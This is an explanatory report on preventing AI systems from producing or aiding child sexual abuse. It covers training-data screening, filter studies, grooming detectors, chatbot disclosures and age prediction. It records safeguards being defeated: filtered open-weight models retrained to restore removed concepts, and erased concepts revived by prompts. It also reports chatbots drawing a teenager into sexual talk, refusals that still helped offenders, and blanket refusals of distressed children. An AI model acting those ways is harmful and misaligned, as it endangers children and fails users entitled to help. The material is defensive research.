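Amazon removed the material before training, which is the purpose of screening, and it would be a pity if other companies concluded that searching only brings bad publicity. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had also found and reported possible CSAM in training data. Meta and Anthropic said they search for it, and Anthropic said it had not reported any. A company that finds nothing may have chosen cleaner sources or searched less thoroughly, and outsiders cannot tell which without knowing the lists, tools and thresholds it used.

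Marcus Rogers, who researches cybersecurity at Purdue University, told 404 Media that companies "just don't want to know" what is in their data. Companies have some legal reason not to look, since doing so may bring new duties and legal risks. The *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced in July 2025, would address this by having NIST write a voluntary framework for screening scraped data and by protecting developers who follow it from lawsuits over the screening, unless they acted recklessly or worse.

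### Why an adult-content filter is not enough

Many developers already remove pornography from their data, but this can leave abuse material behind, which they may not realize. Thorn warns that general filters can miss signals specific to CSAM, including crude attempts to disguise where an image came from. Some abuse images are also not explicit enough for a filter to classify as pornography.

LAION's records are weak evidence that a general filter would work. Most of the abuse images that Stanford found had "unsafe" scores above 0.95, and LAION says the great majority were above 0.99, but Stanford had mainly searched among high-scoring images, so it would mostly find high scores. Thiel also gave LAION hashes for 92 images that scored below 0.95, and nobody knows how many more there were among the entries that Stanford did not check. LAION concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough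 and recommended hash lists from expert organisations.

A general filter also doesn't distinguish abuse images from lawful pornography. If the company deletes both, it won't know which files to report or which websites to avoid in the next crawl. If it keeps adult content, it may keep abuse images too.

### When to delete and when to report

Suppose a training set has a billion images, of which 1,000 are abusive, and the company can run its detector at two settings.

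| Setting | Abusive images flagged | Innocent images flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 950 | 1,000,000 | about 0.1% |
| Strict | 600 | 100 | 86% |

The loose setting is clearly better for deletion. It deletes a thousandth of the company's data and leaves 50 abusive images in the set. The strict setting would keep the million innocent pictures but leave 400 abusive ones.

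The loose setting is unsuitable for reporting because NCMEC would receive more than 1,000 false reports for every true one. Even at the strict setting, one flag in seven is wrong, so a trained reviewer should confirm each file before the company reports it as CSAM.

The same reasoning works for any decision. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged image is abusive, *a* the harm done by acting against an innocent image, and *b* the harm done by failing to act against an abusive one. Acting is the better choice when *pb* is greater than *a*(1 − *p*), which means when

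*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If a company thinks that leaving one abuse image in its training data is as bad as losing 10,000 innocent pictures, it should delete any image with more than about a 0.01% chance of being abuse material. If the image came from a user and the company has already blocked it, waiting for a reviewer does limited harm, whereas a false accusation could make someone lose their account, their job or contact with their children. A company that considers a false accusation 99 times worse than a delay should accuse the user only when the chance is above 99%. An image flagged at the loose setting has, on average, about a 0.1% chance of being abuse material, which is ten times the threshold for deletion and about a thousandth of the threshold for accusation.

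These weights are debatable, but any sensible choice would keep the two thresholds far apart. Amazon's mistake was to use one threshold for both deleting and reporting files. It deleted about 250 files for each one it later confirmed, which is a trivial loss from a collection of billions, but it did harm by automatically reporting all of them.

At 30 seconds a file, one person would need about 9,150 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, to check Amazon's 1.1 million flags. A company can reduce this work by sending reviewers the closest hash matches and highest classifier scores first. The duty to report depends on what the company is aware of, so a lawyer should decide in advance what score amounts to awareness for files the company deletes without review.

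Deleting one harmless image matters little, but many such deletions can cause a problem. A loose filter wrongly removes some kinds of images more often than others. If it removes many harmless pictures of women, for example, or of people from one part of the world, the model will learn less about them. Thorn warns that excessive cleaning can weaken a model at unrelated tasks. The company can look for such a skew by comparing the captions of deleted and kept images, without anyone opening the deleted files.

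### If the model has already been trained

A company that finds CSAM in data it has already used should first deal with the data, including backups and any smaller datasets made from it. It then has to retrain the model, withdraw it or accept the risk of keeping it.

Nobody knows how much a few thousand abuse images change a model trained on billions of pictures. According to the Stanford report quoted in 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024), the images may not have drastically increased what the model could already do by combining sexual content with children, but they probably had some influence. Images that appear many times in the data are a greater worry, because the model is more likely to reproduce them and they show real victims. The company cannot lawfully test for these effects by prompting the model to generate abuse images.

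Retraining on the same data without the confirmed images would remove their influence, but the model could still produce CSAM by combining other things it had learned. A company that retrains should therefore also separate pictures of children from adult sexual content.

A company that finds abuse images in a dataset it has already used for fine-tuning should always fine-tune again from a clean starting model. Ten abuse images in a fine-tuning set of 2,000 are one in 200, compared with about one suspected item in 1.8 million for LAION-5B, and repeating the fine-tuning is fairly cheap.

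The company should not publish an open-weight model until it has retrained it, and should withdraw the model if it is already published. Thiel's report recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, wherever feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that Runway, which had released version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face around the end of August 2024, eight months after the report. Thiel had estimated that thousands of models were already derived from version 1.5. Withdrawing a model at that stage makes it harder for newcomers to find and stops developers from treating it as a respectable starting point, but does little to stop offenders who already have it.

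Accepting the risk is defensible only for a large model that runs on the company's own servers, where the company can check prompts and outputs. The confirmed images should also be few and not heavily repeated, and the next version should use clean data. Stability AI made part of this defence in 2023, saying that Runway had released version 1.5, that its own models were trained on a filtered part of LAION-5B, and that it filtered prompts and outputs on its platform. Google's position was simpler because it had used an earlier LAION dataset only for a research version of its Imagen model that it never released.

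A regulator may order a company to delete a contaminated model. 404 Media notes that the US Federal Trade Commission has previously treated deleting a model as a remedy, particularly in cases about children's data. A company that keeps a contaminated model should therefore record who decided to keep it, what they knew about the images and which safeguards they relied on.

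## Keeping images of children apart from adult sexual content in training data

Models can combine concepts they learned separately, such as children and adult sexual content. This ability is called compositional generalisation, and developers must address it even if they have removed every abuse image from the training data. In October 2025, after following companies' progress for a year, Thorn wrote that more of them need measures against it.

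*Position*, the 2026 paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, demonstrates the effect with a harmless example. The researchers trained image models on photographs of blonde people without glasses and of people with other hair colours who wore glasses. No photograph showed a blonde person in glasses, but the models could generate images of one. The share of generated images showing the combination rose from about 0.1% with 750 training photographs of people in glasses to 1.5% with 1,000.

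If that jump means a model needs a minimum number of examples of each concept before it can combine them, a developer could try to prevent this by including fewer examples of one concept than the minimum.

### The 2024 recommendation

The 2024 paper on safety by design asks developers of open-source image, video and audio models to make "best efforts" to keep children out of any training set that includes adult sexual content. Thorn and its co-authors did not direct this measure at closed developers, probably because those developers can check prompts and outputs on their own servers. The principles that all the signatories accepted are vaguer and commit them only to addressing the risk of combining the two kinds of content in training data. A stricter rule applies to models that make people look younger, which film studios use. Their training data should contain no adult sexual content,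 because someone could otherwise use such a model to turn lawful pornography into abuse material.

For other models, the developer can remove images of children, sexual content, or all images of people. One research team removed all images of people from its training data and afterwards could not get the model to generate a person, but few customers would want such a model.

Few companies say they keep images of children apart from adult sexual content in their training data. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* lists this separation as a commitment. In the 2025 progress report that Thorn compiled from companies' own accounts, only Metaphysic, which makes video for film studios, describes doing it. Metaphysic says its detector for sexual content is about 95% accurate and its age-estimation tools are less accurate. Mistral AI removes all nudity from its image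 data, which should have much the same effect, but it did not offer an image generator of its own. Google, Meta and OpenAI describe removing abuse material or harmful content without mentioning separation, though they may do more than they describe.

### A definition of security based on a game

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (December 2025) is the main test of whether this separation works. It removed images of children from the training data and kept the adult sexual content, because "under 18" is a clearer category than "sexually explicit".

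Nobody can prove that a model will never produce a given kind of image, since there are too many possible prompts to try. The researchers therefore measured how hard it is to get one. They treated misuse as a game with four steps:

1. The attacker alters the model or leaves it as it is.
2. The attacker chooses a prompt.
3. The model generates one image.
4. The attacker wins if the image has the properties they wanted.

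If the attacker wins one round with probability *r*, the chance of at least one win in *n* independent rounds is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The researchers report the smallest *n* for which this chance reaches 95%. For example, an attacker who wins a quarter of the time needs 11 rounds.

The developer sets a time limit, such as 20 years. The model is secure against a given attacker if altering it and making the necessary attempts would take longer than that. At ten seconds an attempt, a closed model would have to withstand more than 60 million attempts. For an open-weight model, the alteration itself should take about as much effort as training a new model from scratch.

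### How many images of children a filter leaves behind

The researchers tried more than 20 automated ways of finding images of children, including age estimators, keyword searches of captions and models that answer questions about a picture. They counted drawings of children and images showing only part of a child's body as images of children. On 10,000 labelled images of people, the best caption-only method found 59% of the images of children, and the best image-only method found 88%. Combining the two raised this to 94%, but also wrongly flagged 35% of the images that showed no child.

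Those mistakes remove a lot of useful data. In the dataset the labelled images came from, about 7% of images show children, but the filter deleted 27% of all images, so roughly three in four deleted images showed no child.

Even a much better filter would leave many images of children in a large dataset. Suppose a developer has 100 million images, and 10 million of them show children.

| Share of the images of children that the filter finds | Images of children left |
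|---|---|
| 94% | 600,000 |
| 99% | 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 99.999% | 100 |

It is not known how many images a filter can miss before a model can combine the two kinds of content. *Position* actively tried to draw out a combination of black hair and glasses, and 64 photographs of people in glasses were enough for it to appear in 9% of the images. The paper concludes that partial cleaning "may be effective, though the bar is high". But those 64 photographs made up about 1.6% of a very small training set, while the 100,000 images missed by a 99% filter would be only about 0.1% of the large one. If the share matters more than the count, the filter could do better than the small experiment suggests.

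### What the filtered models could still generate

Researchers testing the child filter trained image models from scratch on two public datasets, one of 2.3 million images and one of 34.3 million, using the design of the first Stable Diffusion models. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the images and another on the filtered set. The filter left about 9,800 images of children in the smaller dataset and 519,000 in the larger.

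The researchers could not lawfully ask these models for abuse images, so they asked for images of a child wearing glasses. Glasses stood in for sexual content because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child. Human raters judged each image on a seven-point scale, and an attempt counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident that the image showed a child wearing glasses.

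Filtering made this harder, and raters' confidence fell by more than two points on the scale. But an attacker still needed only 12 attempts with the model trained on the smaller dataset and 9 with the other, and better-chosen prompts reduced these numbers to 9 and 7. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* describes this as only a few more than the unfiltered models needed. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of more than one in five, far higher than the roughly one in 20 million that the 20-year limit would require.

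The children also looked older, with raters putting their average age at about 15, compared with seven or eight for those generated by the unfiltered models. This may make a model less useful to some offenders, but a sexual image of a 15-year-old is still abuse material.

People who can download a filtered model can easily restore most of what the filter removed. The filter also gave no measurable protection against the creation of images of a specific child, although that test covered only three children. This is a serious gap because many victims of AI-generated abuse images are real children whom the offender knows.

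A perfect filter would not solve the problem for open-weight models either. To simulate a perfect filter, the researchers chose a cartoon character that first appeared after an existing model was trained, so the training data could not have included it. Prompts alone never produced the character. After the researchers altered the model, 87 of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses.

They conclude that filtering images of children out of training data offers limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones. Better detection could still help a good deal with closed models. Open-weight models also need some protection against alteration.

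### What the models lose

A fully effective filter would leave a model unable to draw children, which would make it useless for illustrating a picture book or a school brochure. Even the imperfect filter affected other subjects. One filtered model had more trouble generating playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures in its data included children. Mothers looked older, and one model more often showed women in a painted or otherwise stylised form.

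A standard measure of image quality hardly changed in most comparisons, so a developer who checked only that score would probably miss these effects. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of the effects but caused others. The researchers expect larger training sets to make related subjects easier to generate, but not to remove the bias in how the model depicts them.

### What a child in glasses can and cannot prove

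The test is strong evidence against relying on current filters to stop a model from learning about children. The filtered models could still draw children, and that result does not depend on how good a proxy glasses are for sexual content.

The number of attempts is much less certain. Most of the images in the test showed faces, and any bodies were clothed. Abuse images can involve poses and bodies that are harder for a model to put together, and some show no face, so real attempts might fail more often than the test suggests. The test also counted an image as a success when a rater was only slightly confident about it, and an offender may want more than that.

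Other differences could make filtering less effective in commercial models than in the study. Commercial models train on far more data, so a filter with the same detection rate would leave more images of children, and larger models are generally better at combining concepts. Finding out which effect is larger would require tests that most researchers cannot lawfully run. The study is therefore not enough evidence for a company to tell a regulator that its model withstands 12 attempts, or any other number.

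### Whether a partial barrier is worth having

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that safeguards reduce harm even if they only make misuse harder. It compares two image models released in 2022. OpenAI filtered sexual content out of DALL-E 2's training data, kept the model on its own servers and checked prompts and outputs. The researchers know of no evidence that people used it on a large scale to make intimate images of particular individuals. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on poorly filtered web data and released it for anyone to download, and versions of it became effective tools for making such images.

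The comparison supports using several safeguards together, but it cannot show how much the data filter contributed. Users could not download or alter DALL-E 2, which may explain most of the difference.

Kamachee and colleagues also counted search results for ten families of open-weight video models. Two families accounted for 86% of the results in three forums for sexual AI content, compared with 40% in three general forums. Misuse is concentrated in a few models, so their developers' decisions matter a great deal. But the counts cover sexual content in general and don't show why users preferred those models. Users may also switch to the least protected model available, so one developer's safeguards will help less if a competitor releases an equally good model without them.

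The filtering study is more sceptical. It points out that people who seek abuse material already break the law to get it, and may share the work of overcoming a barrier. This argument is persuasive for determined offenders with their own copy of a model, because a few extra attempts mean only a minute or two of waiting.

Making a user try more times is more useful on a closed service, because each attempt gives the company another chance to notice. Suppose the company's checks catch 30% of attempts, and a data filter raises the number a user needs from 4 to 12. The user's chance of making them all unnoticed falls from 24% to about 1%. The attempts would not really be independent, because a prompt that gets past a check once will probably do so again, and a user can open several accounts. Nobody has measured the combined effect, but it is a good reason for a closed developer to filter training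 data even though the 2024 measure does not call for this.

Filtering may also make a model less likely to produce a sexual image of a child by accident. In the experiment with hair and glasses, the combination was rare unless the researchers tried to elicit it. A partial filter could therefore be better at protecting users who never wanted such an image than at stopping someone who is trying to make one.

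### Removing the sexual content instead

Nobody seems to have run the same test on a model trained on images of children but without adult sexual content. The closest evidence is from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which its developers retrained on data filtered to reduce explicit images. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) found that the model could still generate nudity. This shows that the filter was incomplete, but not how easily the model would combine nudity with children.

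Removing sexual content is probably the better choice for most companies, though no study has tested this directly. Many image services forbid sexual output, so they would lose little that their customers are allowed to use. Metaphysic's experience suggests that sexual content is easier to detect than age. Removing sexual content may also delete less data. LAION removed about 3% of its dataset's entries to take out most sexual content, while the child filter deleted more than a quarter of each dataset in the test. A model trained on little sexual content is also less useful for making fake nudes of adults.

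Deciding what counts as adult sexual content is difficult. A strict filter will delete paintings, medical pictures and photographs of breastfeeding, while a loose one will keep images from which the model can still learn about naked bodies. Medical pictures of children are especially hard to classify because they can show both a child and nudity. A developer could first exclude all pornography sites, then run a detector with a low threshold on the remaining images.

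A company building a model to generate adult pornography has to remove images of children from the training data, and the filtering study suggests that automated tools cannot do this reliably. The company should keep the model on its own servers and check every prompt and output.

### Safeguards that survive the release of a model

Because offenders favour open-source models, a safeguard that still works after users have altered a model would be more valuable than a slightly better data filter. Researchers have tried several approaches, but none is ready to rely on.

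One approach is to train a model so that it resists harmful retraining, or stops working properly when somebody attempts it. *Patronus* (2025) describes such a defence for image models, meant to keep blocking unsafe content without affecting harmless uses. It reportedly held up after 500 steps of malicious retraining. That is encouraging, but an attacker with a downloaded copy can keep retraining it for as long as they like and try other methods. The filtering study sets a far more demanding standard, that altering a model should cost about as much as training one from scratch.

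An ideal defence would let a user teach a model more about children, or more about adult sexual content, but not both. General defences do not address this problem, and *Position* reports that research on blocking such a combination has hardly begun. Many existing methods also require the developer to train on examples of what the model must not learn, which is illegal in this case. A developer might use harmless stand-ins, or work with a hotline that can lawfully hold the material, but has no assurance that a defence built on stand-ins would work against the real material.

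Other researchers try to erase a concept from a finished model. The method in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* suppressed nudity more effectively than the data filtering behind Stable Diffusion 2.1. Erasure takes less compute than retraining and could be a useful extra safeguard for a closed model. But certain prompts can still bring back concepts that earlier methods had supposedly erased, and the methods don't guarantee that the model has lost the knowledge.

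A more radical idea is to keep sensitive images in a separate store that the model retrieves from as needed. The developer could then withhold the store from some users or from a public release. Like filtering, this depends on sorting the images correctly, and it may also lower the quality of ordinary generated images.

Until one of these methods withstands serious outside testing, a developer planning an open-weight release should remove adult sexual content from the training data and assume that some users will train the released model on such content.

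## Detecting grooming, coercion and requests for abuse material in text

Hash lists and image classifiers cannot detect harm that happens entirely in text. Text is also harder to judge than a picture, because the same words can come from an offender, a survivor or a teacher preparing a lesson.

### Four tasks that need different responses

The model should refuse any request for sexual material about children, whether for a description, a story or a role-play. OpenAI has seen people upload abuse files and ask ChatGPT to describe them in detail, and others try to get it to write stories that put children in sexual situations. Companies should keep a record of refused requests, because someone who makes twenty is a greater concern than someone who makes one.

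Models should also refuse requests for help with grooming, coercion or sextortion, and the refusal has to be complete. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts about risks to children. In one common failure, a model declined the request and then offered a "safer alternative" that would still have helped the offender.

A child who discloses abuse, or who says that somebody is threatening them, has done nothing wrong and should not get a refusal, which can be another barrier for a child already reluctant to ask for help. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (2026), Cha, Shukla and colleagues interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners and showed them chatbots' replies to invented messages from young people in trouble. The practitioners wanted chatbots to help young people reach human help. They valued replies that explained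 the risk, asked about the situation and directed the young person to someone they could trust.

If the child says that sexual images of them are on the service, OpenAI advises developers to direct the child to Report Remove in the UK or to NCMEC's Take It Down. If the child is in immediate danger, the company should contact the emergency services and tell the child how to reach them. It should not alert the parents automatically, because a parent may be the abuser.

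Finally, the model itself may write sexual or manipulative replies to a child. The software should withhold these replies before the child reads them. The fault lies in the product, so the company should correct the model and take no action against the child's account.

A filter that blocks any text about abuse will also block survivors describing what happened to them, parents asking about warning signs, and researchers summarising court cases. Hive's *CSE Text Classifier API* describes a classifier, developed with Thorn, in which a single label covers both text that fantasises about child sexual abuse and text that expresses outrage at it. A company that blocked everything with a high score on that label would block angry parents as well as offenders.

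It is better to judge a request by what the answer would let somebody do. The model can explain to a teacher how grooming works, as prevention charities do, without writing messages that an adult could send to a child. The same limit can apply to everyone, so the company does not have to verify a user's claim to be a researcher.

### Methods, from keyword lists to account histories

The simplest method is a keyword list. According to Thorn's *Trust and Safety Resources*, companies can apply for free access to more than 37,000 terms and phrases in several languages, for use in messaging, search and prompts. A list is fast and cheap, and includes code words that an engineer would not recognise. But it cannot distinguish a survivor's message from an offender's, and a grooming conversation may contain none of the listed terms. A match is therefore more useful as one signal among several than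 as a reason to suspend a user.

A message classifier scores text by its meaning. Hive's classifier accepts English and Spanish and gives each of seven labels a score between 0 and 1. It accepts at most 1,024 characters, or fewer than 200 words, so software has to split a long story into pieces that may make less sense alone. According to Thorn's *Introducing Safer Predict*, the company trained its text models on messages about sextortion, trading in CSAM, requests for children's sexual images and offline abuse. Thorn's *Protect your AI model from misuse* also suggests running a text classifier over written training data.

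Roblox, a games platform popular with children, has released a classifier that flags both disclosures of personal information and requests for it. ROOST points out that the messages a safety team most wants to find may contain no personal data, because they are questions.

A conversation classifier adds up evidence over many messages. Thorn sells grooming classifiers that score each message and then the whole conversation. It says companies can use them only where messages are unencrypted and users can expect the company's rules to apply.

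A language model can also check a conversation against a written policy supplied by the company and return a decision, often with reasons. Staff can change the rules by editing the policy, for example to add exceptions for survivors and teachers. Because these models are slower and cost more to run, ROOST describes pairing them with cheaper ones. If a cheap classifier selects which conversations go to the language model, the classifier needs a low threshold, because any conversation it misses won't reach the language model.

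Some patterns appear only when a company monitors accounts over time, such as weeks of refused requests or a banned user returning under a new name. OpenAI lets developers who build on its models attach a stable identifier to each user, so that OpenAI and the developer can trace repeated misuse to one person. Account monitoring is the most intrusive of these methods. OpenAI says its experts review content for this purpose only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse, and other companies should adopt the same limit.

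### An invented example

Suppose an adult asks a chatbot for advice five times in eleven days. For each request, the software estimates how many times more common such a request is in conversations that involve grooming than in other conversations. The company has a reviewer read any conversation in which these ratios, combined, exceed 100. The numbers are invented.

| Day | What the user wants advice about | Ratio | Combined ratio |
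|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Getting on with a 13-year-old from a sports club | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Choosing a present for the child | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | Talking to the child privately | 5 | 30 |
| 8 | Comforting the child after a family argument | 2 | 60 |
| 11 | Keeping the friendship from the child's parents | 15 | 900 |

The calculation multiplies the odds of grooming by each ratio in turn:

odds after *n* messages = starting odds × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

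No single request has a ratio near 100, and most are things a good coach might ask, but the combined ratio reaches 900 on day 11. If one such conversation in 10,000 involves grooming, the probability that this one does is about 8% by then, compared with 0.15% based on the last request alone. That justifies having a trained person read the conversation but is far too low to justify suspending the user.

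Multiplying the ratios assumes that the requests are independent, but they are not. An adult who buys a child presents is also more likely to talk to that child privately, whether or not the adult means harm, so the true probability is probably lower. A classifier trained on whole conversations can learn these correlations. It also has to keep evidence from earlier days, because a check that started afresh each day would never count more than one of these requests.

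### What the grooming datasets contain

Much research on grooming detection uses PAN-2012, a dataset from a 2012 competition to identify sexual predators in chat logs. Its grooming chats come from Perverted-Justice, a US group whose adult volunteers posed as children to expose offenders. The organisers added a much larger number of other chats, including sexual conversations between consenting adults, which a crude detector would mistake for grooming.

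The decoys are the dataset's main weakness. A volunteer who wants evidence has a reason to keep the conversation going, while a real child may change the subject or stop replying. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) warns that models trained on sting operations may generalise badly, because real victims, police officers and decoys use different language. A follow-up, *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (2025), reports that models give dangerous conversations much lower risk scores when the language is indirect. Victims, police and decoys use different amounts of indirect language, so a model's accuracy also varies across the three groups.

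According to *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020), the decoy chats also include hardly any offenders who spend little time on seduction and soon move on to another child. A detector that has learned to recognise slow trust-building may miss these offenders.

*Toward Integrated Solutions* (An, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on grooming from social science and computer science. Social scientists describe grooming as a process with stages, in which the child's circumstances matter, while computer scientists have mostly reduced the problem to classifying people as predators. This framing suits a competition, but a company also needs to know how far grooming has progressed in a conversation and whether the child needs help.

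### How well early detection works

Early detection means raising an alarm while the conversation is still going on. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on PANC, a dataset built partly from PAN-2012. The test set had 69 grooming chats and 11,733 ordinary ones.

The older method classifies overlapping windows of 50 messages and raises an alarm when it classifies more than five of the last ten windows as grooming. In its training data, every part of a grooming chat is labeled as grooming, including the greetings, so it learns to treat small talk as dangerous. An, Ryu and colleagues instead used labels for individual messages, which show where the offender introduces sexual topics or tries to arrange a meeting. They then trained a second version with a reward for raising the alarm early, but not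 before the first risky message. The approximate counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Method | Grooming chats flagged (of 69) | Flagged at a risky message | Ordinary chats wrongly flagged (of 11,733) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older window method, with a mid-sized model | 69 | 15 | 252 |
| Trained on message labels | 69 | 22 | 40 |
| Message labels and a reward for timing | 68 | 59 | 56 |

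The message labels accounted for most of the fall in false alarms, and the reward mainly improved the timing of alarms. An, Ryu and colleagues count an alarm before the first risky message as an error. This standard is strict, because an early alarm about a real offender could protect a child. But a reviewer who opened the chat at that point would find nothing to act on.

These results are much better than the older ones, but they would not carry over to a live service. About one test chat in 170 involved grooming. On a service where the share is one in 100,000, the last method, at the same error rate, would produce nearly 500 false flags for every correct one.

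Another problem is that the ordinary chats averaged 36 messages and the grooming chats 2,050, so the detector had few chances to wrongly flag each innocent conversation. It raised 56 false alarms in roughly 420,000 ordinary messages, or one for every 7,500. If that rate stayed constant, an innocent conversation of 2,050 messages between friends would have about a one in four chance of triggering an alarm. A company testing a detector should therefore include long, affectionate, harmless conversations.

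### Roblox's Sentinel

Sentinel is the best-documented grooming detector in daily use. Roblox has run it since late 2024 and released the code in August 2025 (Roblox, 2025). Roblox users send an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day.

The system turns each message into an embedding and compares it with chat from users with a long record of good behaviour and with about 13,000 examples from conversations that moderators removed for endangering children. A message closer to the harmful examples gets a higher risk score, and the system ignores messages that resemble neither collection.

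Sentinel then measures the skewness of each user's scores, which is how far a few high values stretch the distribution. Suppose one user's ten messages score 0.1 five times and 0.3 five times, while another's score 0.05 eight times and 0.8 twice. Both average 0.2, but the skewness is zero for the first user and 1.5 for the second. Skewness identifies users who send rare, worrying messages, and it does not penalise people for chatting a lot. Trained analysts investigate flagged users, and their decisions go back into the example collections.

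Roblox says Sentinel helped it send about 1,200 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025, or roughly one for every 900 million messages at the platform's average traffic. It attributes 35% of the cases it detected in that period to this approach. The figures show that the system finds cases, often before anyone complains, but its precision and recall cannot be calculated because Roblox gives neither the share of flags that analysts rejected nor an estimate of what Sentinel missed. Roblox also had reason to publicise a success, since it was facing lawsuits that accused it of failing to protect children (The Star, *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators*, 2025).

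Small companies can use Sentinel, but they have to supply their own examples. Version 2.0 lets a team measure performance on its own labelled data and shows reviewers what caused a flag. A start-up with no confirmed cases has no harmful examples to supply, so it may do better to buy a trained classifier first.

### Whether these systems work on chats with an AI

There seems to be no public test of a detector trained on grooming between people and applied to chatbot conversations. There are good reasons to expect it to do worse on them. In a chat between two people, the detector has both the offender's messages and the child's replies. When an offender asks a chatbot for help, there are no messages from the child, and the request may look like one for ordinary relationship advice. When a child talks to a companion chatbot, the manipulative messages may come from the model, which writes differently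 from an adult in a 2012 chat room.

Research on adults supports this caution. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) found that three widely used content filters consistently failed to detect AI-run romance scams because the conversations looked harmless.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested whether software could recognise replies in which an AI assistant exploits a vulnerability that the user has disclosed. A small language model trained for the task was right 79% of the time from the reply alone, and 83% when it also had the user's message. It scored about 85% on replies from two model families that were not in its training data. Small language models without such training scored only 52% to 53%. The study concerned customers, not children, but its results are a good reason to check replies together with the messages that prompted them, and not to assume that a small general-purpose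 model can detect exploitation with instructions alone.

Larger models do better when they have examples. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues had three leading models grade chatbot replies, giving them similar cases that people had already labelled. The combined grades agreed with parents' judgements about as well as parents agreed with one another (0.55 and 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This supports using language models to sort cases for reviewers. But every test prompt was a single risky message, so the study did not test how many innocent conversations such a system would flag, or whether it could follow a conversation over several weeks.

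A company should treat a classifier built for messages between people as unproven on its chatbot until someone has tested it on chatbot conversations. Until then, the company should give it the same kind of trial period as an image classifier before any flag leads to automatic action.

### Children who disclose abuse to a chatbot

Most safety systems have no category for a child who is being harmed. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) examined 174 categories from 17 classifiers, benchmarks and policies. Of the 144 they could classify, 104 concerned what the model writes, 25 what the user intends, and 15 the user's own situation. None of those 15 covered harm by another person. One benchmark has a category named after domestic harm and neglect, but its definition sets out what the model must not say.

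They also sent five invented disclosures to six consumer chatbots in August 2026. None of the 30 replies contained an open, non-leading question, the kind that guidance on interviewing children recommends after a partial disclosure. All six chatbots recognised the harm when a child reported the abuse of a named friend and asked how to keep it secret. The chatbots did much worse when the child mentioned their own situation in passing. When a child retracted a disclosure, three chatbots accepted the retraction and the other three continued to treat the disclosure as serious.

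Thirty replies are too few to rank chatbots, and the two researchers wrote the messages and scored the replies themselves. The pattern still matters because children often disclose abuse indirectly and may retract what they said.

A benchmark can make this problem worse by rewarding refusals. In *CAREBench*, an automatic one-sentence refusal counted as acceptable 99.9% of the time, even though some prompts come from children in distress. The practitioners Cha and colleagues interviewed would probably judge many of those refusals harmful. A company that uses such a score should have a child-protection specialist read the replies to child users separately.

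Disclosures are difficult to detect automatically. Children often complain that a parent shouted at them, so a sensitive classifier would flag many ordinary family arguments. Egal and Taskin add that existing classifiers are designed to block or refuse, which is the wrong reaction to a disclosure. The safest first step is to improve the chatbot's reply, which does little harm if the child is safe. The company can reserve human review for signs of serious or immediate danger.

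### The chatbot cases and the rules that followed

A Florida mother sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself, alleging that its chatbots had drawn him into sexual conversations. More lawsuits and official inquiries followed. In August 2025 Meta confirmed that internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and said it had removed those passages. A month later the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s that November.

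Some of the cases do not concern sexual behaviour. Panzer (2026) notes in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* that seven lawsuits accused OpenAI of causing psychological harm in 2025. Emotional dependence is a concern in itself and can also make a child easier to manipulate. On the *CAREBench* prompts about dependence, which are written as if by children, GPT-5.5 gave unacceptable replies 44% of the time and Claude Fable 5 did so 17% of the time.

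Rules that took effect in California and Australia in early 2026 restrict sexual content for children on companion chatbots. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go further by banning minors from companion chatbots, requiring age verification and making it a crime to knowingly provide children with chatbots that can produce sexual content (*OpenAI's adult mode hits second delay over child safety concerns*, 2026). Restrictions that apply only to children depend on knowing which users are children, and many children do not give their real age.

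### Age prediction and its errors

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the model uses the account's age, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* states that an account may move to a version for teenagers if the prediction changes, and that an adult can leave that version by verifying their age.

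The system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to summaries by The Decoder and Sherwood News of a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. The Decoder puts the number of under-age users at about 100 million a week, so about 12 million children would get adult settings. This mattered particularly because OpenAI was planning to allow erotic conversations for adults. Its wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, and OpenAI then postponed it indefinitely.

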